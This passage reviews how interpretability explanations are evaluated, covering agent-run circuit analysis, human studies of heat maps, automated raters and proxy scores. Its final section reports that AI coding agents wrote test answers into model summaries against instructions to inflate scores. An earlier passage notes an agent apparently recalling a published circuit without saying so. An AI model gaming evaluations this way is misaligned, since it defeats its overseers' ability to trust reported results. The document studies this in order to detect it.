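Haklay and colleagues then found that some of the published explanations were doubtful. The experts had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. The team checked 150 examples of ordinary text, and the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of them. The head might do this more reliably on the sentences that the experts studied, but in that case "previous-token head" is too broad a name for it.

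Another paper had labelled 40 heads in Llama 7B as "value fetchers". In prompts that list which object is in which box, these heads supposedly retrieve the object from the box in question. Over 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the right object more than half the time. One head did so 90% of the time and another only 2%. An agent could therefore lose marks for describing the other 28 heads accurately.

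The agent might also have known the answers already. When the team asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the heads by number and gave their roles. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall some of the circuit. This wasn't obvious from the agent's work, because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly didn't use the published terms, and still got some components wrong. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude said it didn't know the published findings, but it guessed a mechanism much like the one in the paper.

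To see how much memory mattered, the team corrupted the results of the experiments on the Mary and John circuit. They shuffled each result and mixed it with the original:

noisy result = (1 − *α*) × original + *α* × shuffled

If Claude were only reciting the published circuit, it should have done equally well with pure noise. Its accuracy hardly changed as *α* rose to 0.7, but fell substantially beyond that. It must therefore have been using the experiments.

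The flat part of the curve is ambiguous because Claude may have picked out the real pattern from noisy results, or it may have filled the gaps from memory. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.9 of its attention. With *α* at 0.7, "Mary" keeps about 0.27, and shuffling might give 0.63 to some other word. That single result is misleading, but if the noise falls on a different word in each prompt, a careful reader could still find the real pattern across ten prompts.

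### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines which words it attends to, and another that determines what it copies from them. The team swapped each set separately between two heads, and measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (*JSD*):

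distance = ½ (√*JSD* after swapping attention weights + √*JSD* after swapping copying weights)

Heads that share a job should be close together by this measure, and far from heads with other jobs. If *a* is a head's average distance from the rest of its own group, and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group, its silhouette score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. A head with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4 scores 0.75. If it were in the wrong group, so that the two distances were reversed, it would score −0.75. The average scores for five circuits were as follows:

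| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Simpler system's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups beat random ones on every circuit, which is some evidence that the test measures shared function. Groupings that agreed more with the experts' also tended to score higher, except on Pythia, where agreement and score were almost unrelated. But even the experts' scores are low on a scale that goes up to 1. Either the heads in each group are only loosely similar in function, or swapping heads disrupts the model for reasons that have little to do with function. The agent's scores also varied a lot between runs. Its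 best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, well above the experts'.

Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and say it doesn't solve all the problems they found. For example, an agent that remembered the published groups would do well on it. Two heads that barely affect the output could also look interchangeable even if they do different things. The score depends only on the grouping, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly but described them all as detecting punctuation would lose no points.

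## Do people understand a model better when its explanations score higher?

When one method of explaining an image classifier does better than another on a removal test, researchers who publish the result usually hope that the better-scoring heat maps will also help people understand the classifier better. This assumes that higher-scoring explanations are more correct and that more correct explanations help people. Several teams have tested both assumptions together by comparing scores with people's performance. More recently, researchers have also tested the second assumption by setting the correctness of explanations to known levels.

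### Scores and performance across methods

The direct comparisons date from 2021 and 2022, and they use image classifiers that are now old. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether heat maps help people predict a classifier's answers. They gathered data from 1,150 people online, and about 240 per task passed their screening. In each of three rounds, participants saw five photos with the classifier's answers, usually with heat maps, and then predicted its answers to seven new photos. The new photos had no heat maps because a heat map can give away the answer without teaching anyone how the classifier works.

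One task used wolves and huskies, with a classifier that relied on the background. Another used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The last used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused.

To calculate a usefulness score, the team divided the accuracy of people who had trained with heat maps by the accuracy of people who had trained without them. A score above 1 means the heat maps helped. After the first round with wolves and huskies, people who had seen GradCAM maps predicted 77.6% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.7% for people who had seen none, a ratio of 1.39. The table combines the three rounds. Occlusion covers parts of the photo and records how the output changes. The control is a heat map that marks visually striking areas without using the classifier.

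| Heat map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

GradCAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the wolves and huskies. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

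Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with a deletion score, the result of a removal test on the heat map's top-ranked pixels. They describe the relationship as weak and possibly negative. On the two tasks where heat maps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. But each task had only six methods, too few for even a correlation of 0.8 to be statistically significant. The deletion score was a poor guide to choosing among these methods, but these results don't show that it is unrelated to usefulness in general.

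Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants to judge whether a classifier had labelled photos correctly. Participants saw each photo with the classifier's label and confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. On photos of everyday things and animals, their average accuracy was 72.4% with the confidence alone, 72.6% with GradCAM, and 72.1% with a heat map from a separate network that marks the most noticeable object without using the classifier. Accuracy was higher, at 76.1%, with three similar training photos. In a follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, accuracy was also higher with similar photos (77%) than with GradCAM (68%).

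They also correlated participants' accuracy with three common scores, using 150 everyday photos and 150 photos of dog breeds. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM on the everyday photos. They were between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on the dog photos and for a second attribution method on both collections.

These correlations are low but only weak evidence about correctness. All three scores compare the heat map with a box that people drew around the object, so the correct explanation of the husky classifier would score poorly. The classifier was also right about every photo in this part of the analysis, so the right response was always "yes", and a heat map that made people more willing to accept any label would have looked effective.

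Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, also report that scores computed without people don't match human performance. According to the paper's full title, the two are uncorrelated, but the paper compares rankings and reports no correlation coefficient. Its 62 participants looked at photos of faces and said whether each person was happy or angry. They first saw only the 5% of pixels that an attribution method ranked highest, then more in steps up to 60%. People did best with pixels chosen by Guided Backpropagation, next best with layer-wise relevance propagation, and worst with the plain gradient. When the classifier received the same masked photos, no method was consistently best, and the gradient sometimes came first.

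Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when researchers replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers. The method tends to mark edges, and the edges of a mouth are probably enough for a person to recognise a smile. The participants judged the face and never predicted the classifier's answer, so they could do well without learning anything about the classifier. Of these three studies, only the one by Colin and colleagues measured whether people understood the model.

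### Why comparing methods doesn't isolate correctness

Even a forward simulation study has trouble isolating the effect of correctness if it compares existing methods, because the methods also differ in other ways. GradCAM marks broad regions, while gradient maps are often scattered dots. If people learn more from GradCAM, it may be because broad regions are easier to read. Baer and colleagues make this objection to the earlier studies, and add that the methods' scores often differed so little that any effect on people might have been too small to detect.

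Differences in appearance can also hide the benefit of a correct explanation. Suppose people correctly predict 60% of a classifier's answers when they see a tidy but incorrect heat map. Making the heat map correct would add 10 percentage points, and making it cluttered would subtract 15. A method that produces correct but cluttered heat maps would then score 55%, and a researcher comparing the two methods would wrongly conclude that correct heat maps make people's predictions worse.

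Colin and colleagues found some evidence that simpler heat maps, measured by how well they compress as JPEG files, are more useful. The simplest ones were the most useful on the wolves and huskies, but the results for the leaves were inconclusive. Usefulness was more closely related to how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. A heat map can show that a classifier uses a fox's ears without showing whether it uses their length or their pointed shape, so even a perfectly correct heat map might not help people predict the classifier's answers.

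People can also do well on photos without help from the explanation. Participants in the study by Nguyen and colleagues often made the right decision even when the heat map missed the object, presumably because they could see for themselves what the photo showed.

One way to control for the appearance of explanations is to present them all in the same format. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used the same style of bar chart throughout. They showed 796 people explanations of two models that predict the price of Airbnb listings, and asked which model would be more accurate. Some participants saw random feature importances as a placebo. Others saw the weights of a ridge regression model, which is simple enough for its weights to serve as the explanation.

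With one set of data, people chose the better model 55.1% of the time with the real weights and 49.5% with the placebo. With a second set, which had eight more features, the figures were 46.7% and 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with no useful information chose the model with the lower error on screen, which was the right choice in six of the ten comparisons in the second set. Correct weights evidently don't guarantee better decisions. But the experiment doesn't test understanding in the sense used here, because people had to pick the more accurate model, not predict what either model would do.

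Other researchers have directly varied how correct explanations are, but only by comparing correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. Baer and colleagues describe three such experiments, in which participants classified birds or architectural styles, or solved logic puzzles, with the help of an AI system. Participants did worse when the system's explanations were wrong. Those classifying birds and buildings were not asked to predict the system's output, so the wrong explanations may have changed how much they relied on the system without changing how well they understood it.

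### Setting correctness to known levels

Baer and colleagues avoided these problems by inventing both the data and the classifier. Each participant saw a series of 200-point curves. Each curve was a random walk with a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, added somewhere in it. The supposed classifier labeled curves with a peak "A" and curves with a valley "B", so a correct explanation highlighted those 30 points.

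The random parts contained peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the right one was hard to find without the highlight. Participants still had to check whether the curve went up or down at the highlight, so the highlight alone didn't reveal the answer. They also had no knowledge of the subject to use, as they might with photos of dogs.

The researchers made an explanation less correct by sliding its highlight sideways. At 70% correctness, the highlight was shifted by 9 points, so 70% of it still covered the added peak or valley and the rest covered the random curve next to it. The colours, smoothness and general appearance of the highlights stayed the same at every level of correctness.

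The researchers recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and randomly assigned each of them to one of four levels of correctness. Participants predicted the classifier's answers for 20 curves and learned after each one whether they were right. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Finally, they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

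| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, and 16.5 points lower at 55%. Both differences are statistically significant. Only the position of the highlight changed, so this is good evidence that correctness affects whether people can predict a classifier, which the comparisons between methods could not show.

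The comparison between 85% and 100% correctness was inconclusive. Average accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. A small loss of correctness might make no difference, or people might get about three more of the 20 test answers wrong. Baer and colleagues think existing explanation methods could plausibly differ in correctness by this much, so this comparison matters most to someone choosing between them.

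Between 70% and 55%, the researchers detected no further fall in accuracy and could rule out one of 10 points or more. They suggest that below some threshold between 100% and 70%, further errors hardly matter. A simpler explanation for part of this result is that average accuracy at 70% was already down to 54.4%, so another 10-point fall would have taken participants well below what they would get by guessing. The lack of a further fall may be due more to the test than to how people use explanations.

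There was also a split between participants that the averages don't show. With fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test answers right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15. Lower correctness seems to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the highlight, rather than making everyone slightly worse. But even fully correct explanations were not enough for most people to reach 16.

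Some people predicted well without describing the rule correctly. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct explanations and got at least 16 answers right, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, and two found no pattern or mentioned only the highlight. These 11 may have learned to respond to the shape under the highlight without being able to put it into words. When the explanations were 85% correct, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only eight of them got at least 16 answers right. Measuring only prediction would therefore count different people as understanding the classifier than measuring only description would.

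People's own sense of understanding was a less reliable measure of how well they understood the AI. When explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That fell to 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%, but the predictions of those two groups were barely better than guesses. Ratings of understanding correlated weakly to moderately with the accuracy of participants' predictions when explanations were fully correct, and hardly at all when they weren't.

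### What an invented classifier leaves open

The experiment shows that correctness can matter to people, but not that a better score on a removal test will help them, because Baer and colleagues set correctness directly and never computed such a score. For a real model, a researcher has only the score, and many faithfulness measures did little better than chance when other researchers tested them against known answers. It is also unknown where existing methods would fall on the scale from 55% to 100%.

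The invented explanations were also wrong in only one way, by pointing slightly to one side. Real methods can scatter importance over the whole input, or mark edges regardless of what the model does. People might find such errors easier or harder to ignore than a misplaced highlight. And because every participant had an explanation, the experiment can't show whether a 70% correct highlight was useless or misleading. A group without highlights would have helped to answer that.

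The classifier was always right, so a correct explanation of its answer also showed what separated the two classes. In contrast, a correct explanation of the husky classifier would say that it relied on snow, which is useless for recognising a husky, and a person who knows dogs might refuse to believe it. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the model and of the explanation separately.

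Expertise could also change the result. A cardiologist reading a heart trace might notice that a highlight sits just beside an abnormal beat and mentally correct for it. The participants could not do this because the curves they saw were meaningless.

### Do automated interpretability scores agree with people?

Automated interpretability uses language models as raters, and researchers have mostly checked whether these models agree with human raters. Such agreement is different from understanding the model being studied. A person and a scoring model might agree that a feature responds to days of the week, even if neither could explain how the studied model uses that feature. To measure understanding, researchers could show people descriptions of a model's features and have them predict its output, but none of the three projects below did that.

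In OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2, contractors wrote and evaluated descriptions of the model's neurons. OpenAI found that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, but apparently judged them by the simulation score itself. This comparison can't validate the score because it doesn't measure how closely the score matches a human rater's opinion of a description.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, directly measured how well language models' judgments agree with people's. They regard human evaluation as the gold standard, and language models as valid evaluators only to the extent that the two sets of judgments correlate strongly. They also left written descriptions out of the evaluation, because a low score might otherwise reflect a poor description of a clear feature.

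In the test, the rater sees five short passages with some tokens highlighted. Four passages activate the feature, and their highlights mark the tokens where it activates. The fifth is an intruder that does not activate the feature, and its highlights are on random tokens. The rater has to pick the intruder, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing. If the four passages have something recognisable in common, the rater should be able to spot the intruder more often than that.

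The human raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves. On 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, they found the intruder 65% of the time on average. When the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations, this rose to 78%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the same test, and the rank correlation between its accuracy on each feature and the human accuracy was 0.85. The table gives ordinary correlations with the human scores for several automated raters:

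| Automated rater | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Small model that compares passages by similarity | 0.48 |

The two people's scores also agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 features that had only three to five tests each. On this set, Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, so its apparent agreement with human scores depends partly on who does the scoring.

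This strong agreement suggests that a good language model can replace a person on this task. The evidence is limited because both raters had designed the test and knew SAEs well, and they saw only 10 to 20 tests for most features. People without that background might find fewer patterns, or different ones.

People and language models could also agree because they use the same shortcut. Paulo and Belrose matched the number of highlights in the intruder to the average for the other passages, but not how they were arranged. Some features activate on several neighbouring tokens, so scattered highlights might help both a person and a language model identify the intruder. Even without a shortcut, finding the intruder shows only that the activating passages share a pattern. In the earlier experiment with BERT, readers found patterns as often for arbitrary mixtures of neurons as for single neurons,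 so a pattern that people can see needn't be one that the model being explained uses.

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used raters who had no part in designing the test. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a description, such as "lizard", with 15 images, and selected the images that showed it. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these selections and the neuron's activations, which the workers didn't see. Nobody asked the workers whether the description was good. Their task was much the same as GPT-4's when it simulates a neuron, except that they gave yes-or-no answers.

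Unlike the common check that uses only the images that activate a neuron most, this approach can detect descriptions that are too broad, but it needs labels for many more images. In an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that labelling every image would cost about $600 for a single description. Their study cost $720 in total, and they estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 without two cost-saving methods. Showing workers the most informative images, and correcting the calculation for that choice, cut the cost about 30-fold. Combining workers' answers with a statistical method that allows for their mistakes cut it about fivefold again.

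They evaluated descriptions from five methods for 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, with 90 images per neuron and two workers per image. They had already scored the same methods automatically, with SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, in place of the workers. The average correlations with the neurons' activations were as follows:

| Method that wrote the descriptions | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | ViT-B-16, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, people |
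|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

For ViT-B-16, people and SigLIP ranked the five methods in the same order. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth place to second, which gives a rank correlation of 0.7. The workers' scores for the second- and third-place methods were too close to separate with confidence, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

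SigLIP also helped to write the Linear Explanations, so its scores might have been biased towards them. The workers ranked Linear Explanations first too, so such a bias is unlikely to be the only reason they came first in SigLIP's ranking. The study also reports a ranking that combines the workers' answers with SigLIP's predictions. For ResNet-50, the combined ranking is closer to SigLIP's, but some of that agreement comes from including SigLIP's own predictions, so the table uses the workers' answers alone.

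Those answers were noisy, and workers made mistakes on about 13% of images in a pilot test. Because most concepts are rare, even agreement between workers can be weak evidence. If a concept appears in 1% of images and two workers independently say they see it in an image, there is only about a 31% chance that it is there. Such errors probably explain part of the gap between the people's scores and SigLIP's. They also make it hard to judge single neurons, and the close match in the table is between averages over 100 neurons. A researcher could reasonably use SigLIP to compare these methods, but the table doesn't show that its score for a particular neuron would match a careful person's.

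The highest average correlation was only about 0.2, even when the researchers combined people's answers with SigLIP's. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that researchers need better explanation methods, models that are easier to interpret, or both.

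## Can computation replace studies with people?

A language model can score descriptions of 100,000 SAE features for a few hundred dollars. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that paying people to label every image would cost about that much for a single description. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that even a simple experiment with people takes time and often needs approval from an ethics board, and a machine learning researcher may not have the resources for it.

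Computation is also easier to repeat. Anyone with the code, the data and the random seed can rerun a removal test and get the same number. A second group of participants will differ from the first, and small details of a study can change what people do. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which the words people marked as important depended heavily on whether the interface let them mark several at once. But repeatability is only a form of reliability, and van der Ben and colleagues found that some automated scores are not reliable across different passages.

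### What people can't judge

Some researchers object to human judgement itself, regardless of cost. Herman worries that people's preferences favour persuasive explanations over transparent ones, and an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani is consistent with this. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants in that experiment trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. A researcher who chose explanations by how much people trusted the model would have picked the misleading ones.

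Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to ratings would hold even if people had no such preference, because a rater can't see how the model got from the input to the output. Schuff and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment in which an explanation of system A is both correct and convincing. System B then replaces system A and reaches the same answer in a different way, but the explanation stays the same. The rater sees no change, so the explanation is as convincing as before, but it is now wrong.

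This seems decisive against using ratings to test correctness, but it doesn't rule out forward simulation, which relies on people's predictions instead. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the people who saw misplaced highlights had no way to tell that the highlights were misplaced, but they still made worse predictions.

### How many papers include a human study?

Few researchers in the field seem to recruit participants. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research papers. They narrowed these to 253 by searching for terms that suggest human evaluation. After reading the 253, they found that 128 had tested an explanation method with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

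The figure is best read as a minimum. The narrower search covered only titles and abstracts, and it required "human", "user" or a close variant just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but not "study". It would have missed a paper whose abstract mentions "a user study with 40 radiologists" unless the paper also used one of the listed phrases there or in its title. The 18,254 also include papers that mention explainable AI without proposing a method to test.

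Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true number of papers with a human study were ten times their count, it would be only 7% of papers. Allowing for a tenfold undercount may not be enough, because Nauta and colleagues found user studies in one in five papers, nearly 30 times Suh and colleagues' rate. Nauta and colleagues reviewed only papers that introduced an explanation method, so both figures could be right. In both reviews, most papers have no human study.

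Many of the existing studies with people are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them choose between it and an obviously flawed alternative.

### Human studies use proxies too

A study with people relies on a proxy if it gives them an easier task than the one that matters, or records their opinions instead of their performance. Buçinca and colleagues tested both kinds of proxy. They simulated an AI that predicted whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and was correct 75% of the time. Some of its explanations showed four photos of plates that it rated as similar. Others listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

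In one experiment, 183 people saw each plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide, which is a version of forward simulation. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both a recommendation from the AI and an explanation.

| | Similar photos | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
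| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Results on the prediction task did not show that people would catch more of the AI's mistakes with the photos. People's preferences did not show this either, because they reversed when people had to make a decision, and most then preferred the explanations that left them more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes.

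Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People have to study an explanation to predict what the AI will do, but they can make a decision by just accepting its recommendation. The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding, and eight preferred the photos, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

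The experiments used only one task and an invented AI, although the main results held when the team repeated both experiments. The results mean that researchers can't assume better predictions will lead to better decisions. Forward simulation can still test whether people can predict a model, which is how Colin and colleagues and Baer and colleagues used it.

Study participants can also be a proxy for the intended users. Suh and colleagues found many papers that tested college students in place of pilots, doctors or security experts. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a convenience sample of 28 student volunteers, 18 of whom rated their familiarity with language models at the highest level. People who seldom use such models might benefit more or less from the same explanations.

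### Checking a proxy against people

A researcher who can't afford a study with people for every new method might still run one to test whether a cheaper score can replace the others. Doshi-Velez and Kim want human experiments to validate a proxy before it is used, except when a method is still immature or the experiments would be unethical.

A proxy may also suit one task and not another. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and people's performance in each cell. Patterns in the table could help researchers predict which methods would suit a new task. But each cell would require a separate experiment in a real application, which they admit is expensive.

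Schuff and colleagues want researchers to check every proxy against human signals, such as people's performance, their ratings or the time they take. They did this for HotpotQA, a benchmark in which a system answers a question from Wikipedia articles and picks out the sentences that support its answer. One question is "What is the area of the desert that Ghanzi is in the middle of?" A good explanation needs the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and the one that gives the Kalahari's area. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, which combines how closely the answer and the chosen sentences match those of human annotators.

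Schuff and colleagues recruited 75 people to evaluate 15 systems, with five people per system. Ten systems were real entries from the leaderboard, and five were artificial, such as one that gave correct answers with random supporting sentences. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human measures were below 0.5. People found several of the real systems more usable than one that gave the annotators' own answers and supporting sentences and therefore had a perfect joint F1.

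With so few people per system, the exact ranking is uncertain. The study also can't show which system's explanations were more correct, because Schuff and colleagues assume the explanations are correct and examine only what a reader can perceive. A score validated against ratings can at best stand in for them, so, like the ratings, it won't reflect how the model works. Schuff and colleagues add that a score validated with one group, such as high-school students, might not work for another.

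### Scores trained on human ratings

Researchers can also collect many human responses once and train a model to predict further ones. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) offers more than 130,000 responses about units in image models for this purpose. It also tested two simple predictors, how sparsely a unit activates and how much local contrast its activation maps have, but neither was meaningfully related to how interpretable the unit was to people.

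Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, trained PASTA, a score that predicts how people would rate explanations of image classifiers. Their 24 annotators gave 633,000 ratings to explanations from 20 methods. They rated, among other things, whether an explanation matched how they would explain the class and whether it was easy to understand. An existing model that handles both images and text converts each explanation into a list of numbers, and a small network predicts the rating from that list.

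Kazmierczak and colleagues tested PASTA on methods and images that were not in its training data. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The best version of PASTA scored 0.47 on whether an explanation matched the annotator's own, while a single annotator scored 0.85. On ease of understanding, PASTA scored 0.24 and an annotator 0.73. The annotators' scores may be slightly too high, because the team compared each annotator with the most common of five ratings, one of which was presumably the annotator's own.

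The 2024 version of the paper also compares PASTA's ranking of three methods with that of an earlier benchmark. Two of the methods, RISE and Guided Backpropagation, were new to PASTA. The benchmark put RISE first, GradCAM second and Guided Backpropagation last. PASTA also put Guided Backpropagation last, far behind the others, but it placed GradCAM slightly ahead of RISE (3.15 against 3.11). Kazmierczak and colleagues call the rankings consistent, which overstates the agreement because the top two methods are in the opposite order. The benchmark itself compares heat maps with those of a program that imitates people, so this test only compares PASTA with another stand-in for people.

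PASTA best predicts ratings on the question about the annotator's own explanation, which measures plausibility. Even if it predicted them perfectly, it would probably give a low score to a heat map that correctly showed the husky classifier relying on snow.

### Simulated participants

A researcher can also prompt a language model to answer as a participant would, instead of training a score, but recent comparisons with real people are discouraging. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that when small changes in wording greatly changed the meaning, the models' answers differed notably from people's. This happened even with Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained specifically on people's responses in psychology studies. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking language models against human responses for every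 new application, which removes much of the advantage of using a model instead of people.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran the same experiment with 30 people and with GPT-4o as a synthetic participant. The experiment tested how well algorithms learn someone's preferred writing style over repeated interactions. GPT-4o did not simulate people accurately, and its writing and judgements showed hints of bias and a lack of depth. They present this as a case study in the difficulties of the approach, not a general verdict on simulated participants.

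According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), simulated answers also vary with the assigned persona, the phrasing of the prompt and the order of the options. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to test the questions rather than to replace people. Researchers read the simulated reasoning to find out whether different groups of people might misunderstand a question, then fix it before real people answer it. A poor simulation does less harm in this role because the results still come from people.

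These studies don't involve explanations of models. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, come closer, with a version of forward simulation in which GPT-4o takes the place of the participant. It reads a printed summary of a small predictive model, such as

*y* = 2.98*x₀* + 1.97*x₁* + 0.03*x₂* + 0.01

and answers questions about it. For example, if *x₀* is 2 and the other inputs are 0, the model predicts 2 × 2.98 + 0.01 = 5.97. Other questions ask which input matters most, or what value of an input would produce a given output. The interpretability score is the share of questions that GPT-4o answers correctly.

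The scores correlated well with those from other language models that took the tests, at 0.83 for GPT-5.4 and 0.85 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the team designed the score to measure what AI agents can interpret, and says it is unclear how well it reflects what people can interpret. A language model might easily interpret a 20-term equation that most people would give up on.

### When the score becomes the target

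A proxy can pass an honest validation study and fail later. Suppose a score is the sum of *Q*, the quality people care about, and *E*, anything else that happens to raise the score, such as the size of a heat map. If *Q* and *E* vary independently from method to method, the correlation between the score and quality is

*r* = *σ_Q* / √(*σ_Q*² + *σ_E*²)

where *σ_Q* and *σ_E* are the standard deviations of *Q* and *E* across the methods. Among existing methods, which nobody designed with the score in mind, *σ_Q* might be 2 and *σ_E* might be 1. The correlation is then 2/√5, or about 0.89, and the score looks excellent.

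Developers now start to design methods that score well. Enlarging a heat map is easier than improving an explanation, so the new methods differ mostly in *E*. If *σ_Q* is 1 and *σ_E* is 4, the correlation falls to 1/√17, or about 0.24. The validation study's result still holds for the methods it covered, but those methods are no longer in use. Schuff and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

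They looked for the effect in HotpotQA by comparing systems submitted within 12 months of each other. Joint F1 had a moderate positive correlation with human ratings in the earlier periods, but the correlations were lower in later periods, and some were negative. This evidence is weak because there were only ten real systems over about three years, which leaves only a few in each period. The correlations could also have fallen because the later systems were all about equally good, which would make *σ_Q* smaller. In the first example, reducing *σ_Q* from 2 to 0.5 lowers the correlation to 0.45, even if nobody has exploited the score.

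Kazmierczak and colleagues produced the effect deliberately with RISE, which covers an image with random masks and normally selects masks by the classifier's score for the class. They replaced some or all of that score with PASTA's predicted rating. For a photo labelled "home or hotel", selecting by PASTA alone raised the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32, but a computational measure of correctness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The heat map marked areas it should not have and missed others. The predicted rating also rose for a "Renaissance" image, but the correctness measure hardly changed. These are only two examples, and the correctness measure is also a proxy. The team warns that optimising for human preferences alone ignores what the model does.

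In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, AI coding agents repeatedly rewrote predictive models to improve their accuracy and interpretability scores. Singh and colleagues told the agents not to write the test answers into the models' printed summaries, but some did it anyway. The team detected this by using 43 questions during development and holding back another 157, on which the models containing the answers did much worse. Among the remaining models, scores on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.65.

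Holding back questions exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on those questions. If an agent found a format that language models read easily but people can't follow, the score would rise on both the original and the held-back questions, and only a test with people would reveal the problem.

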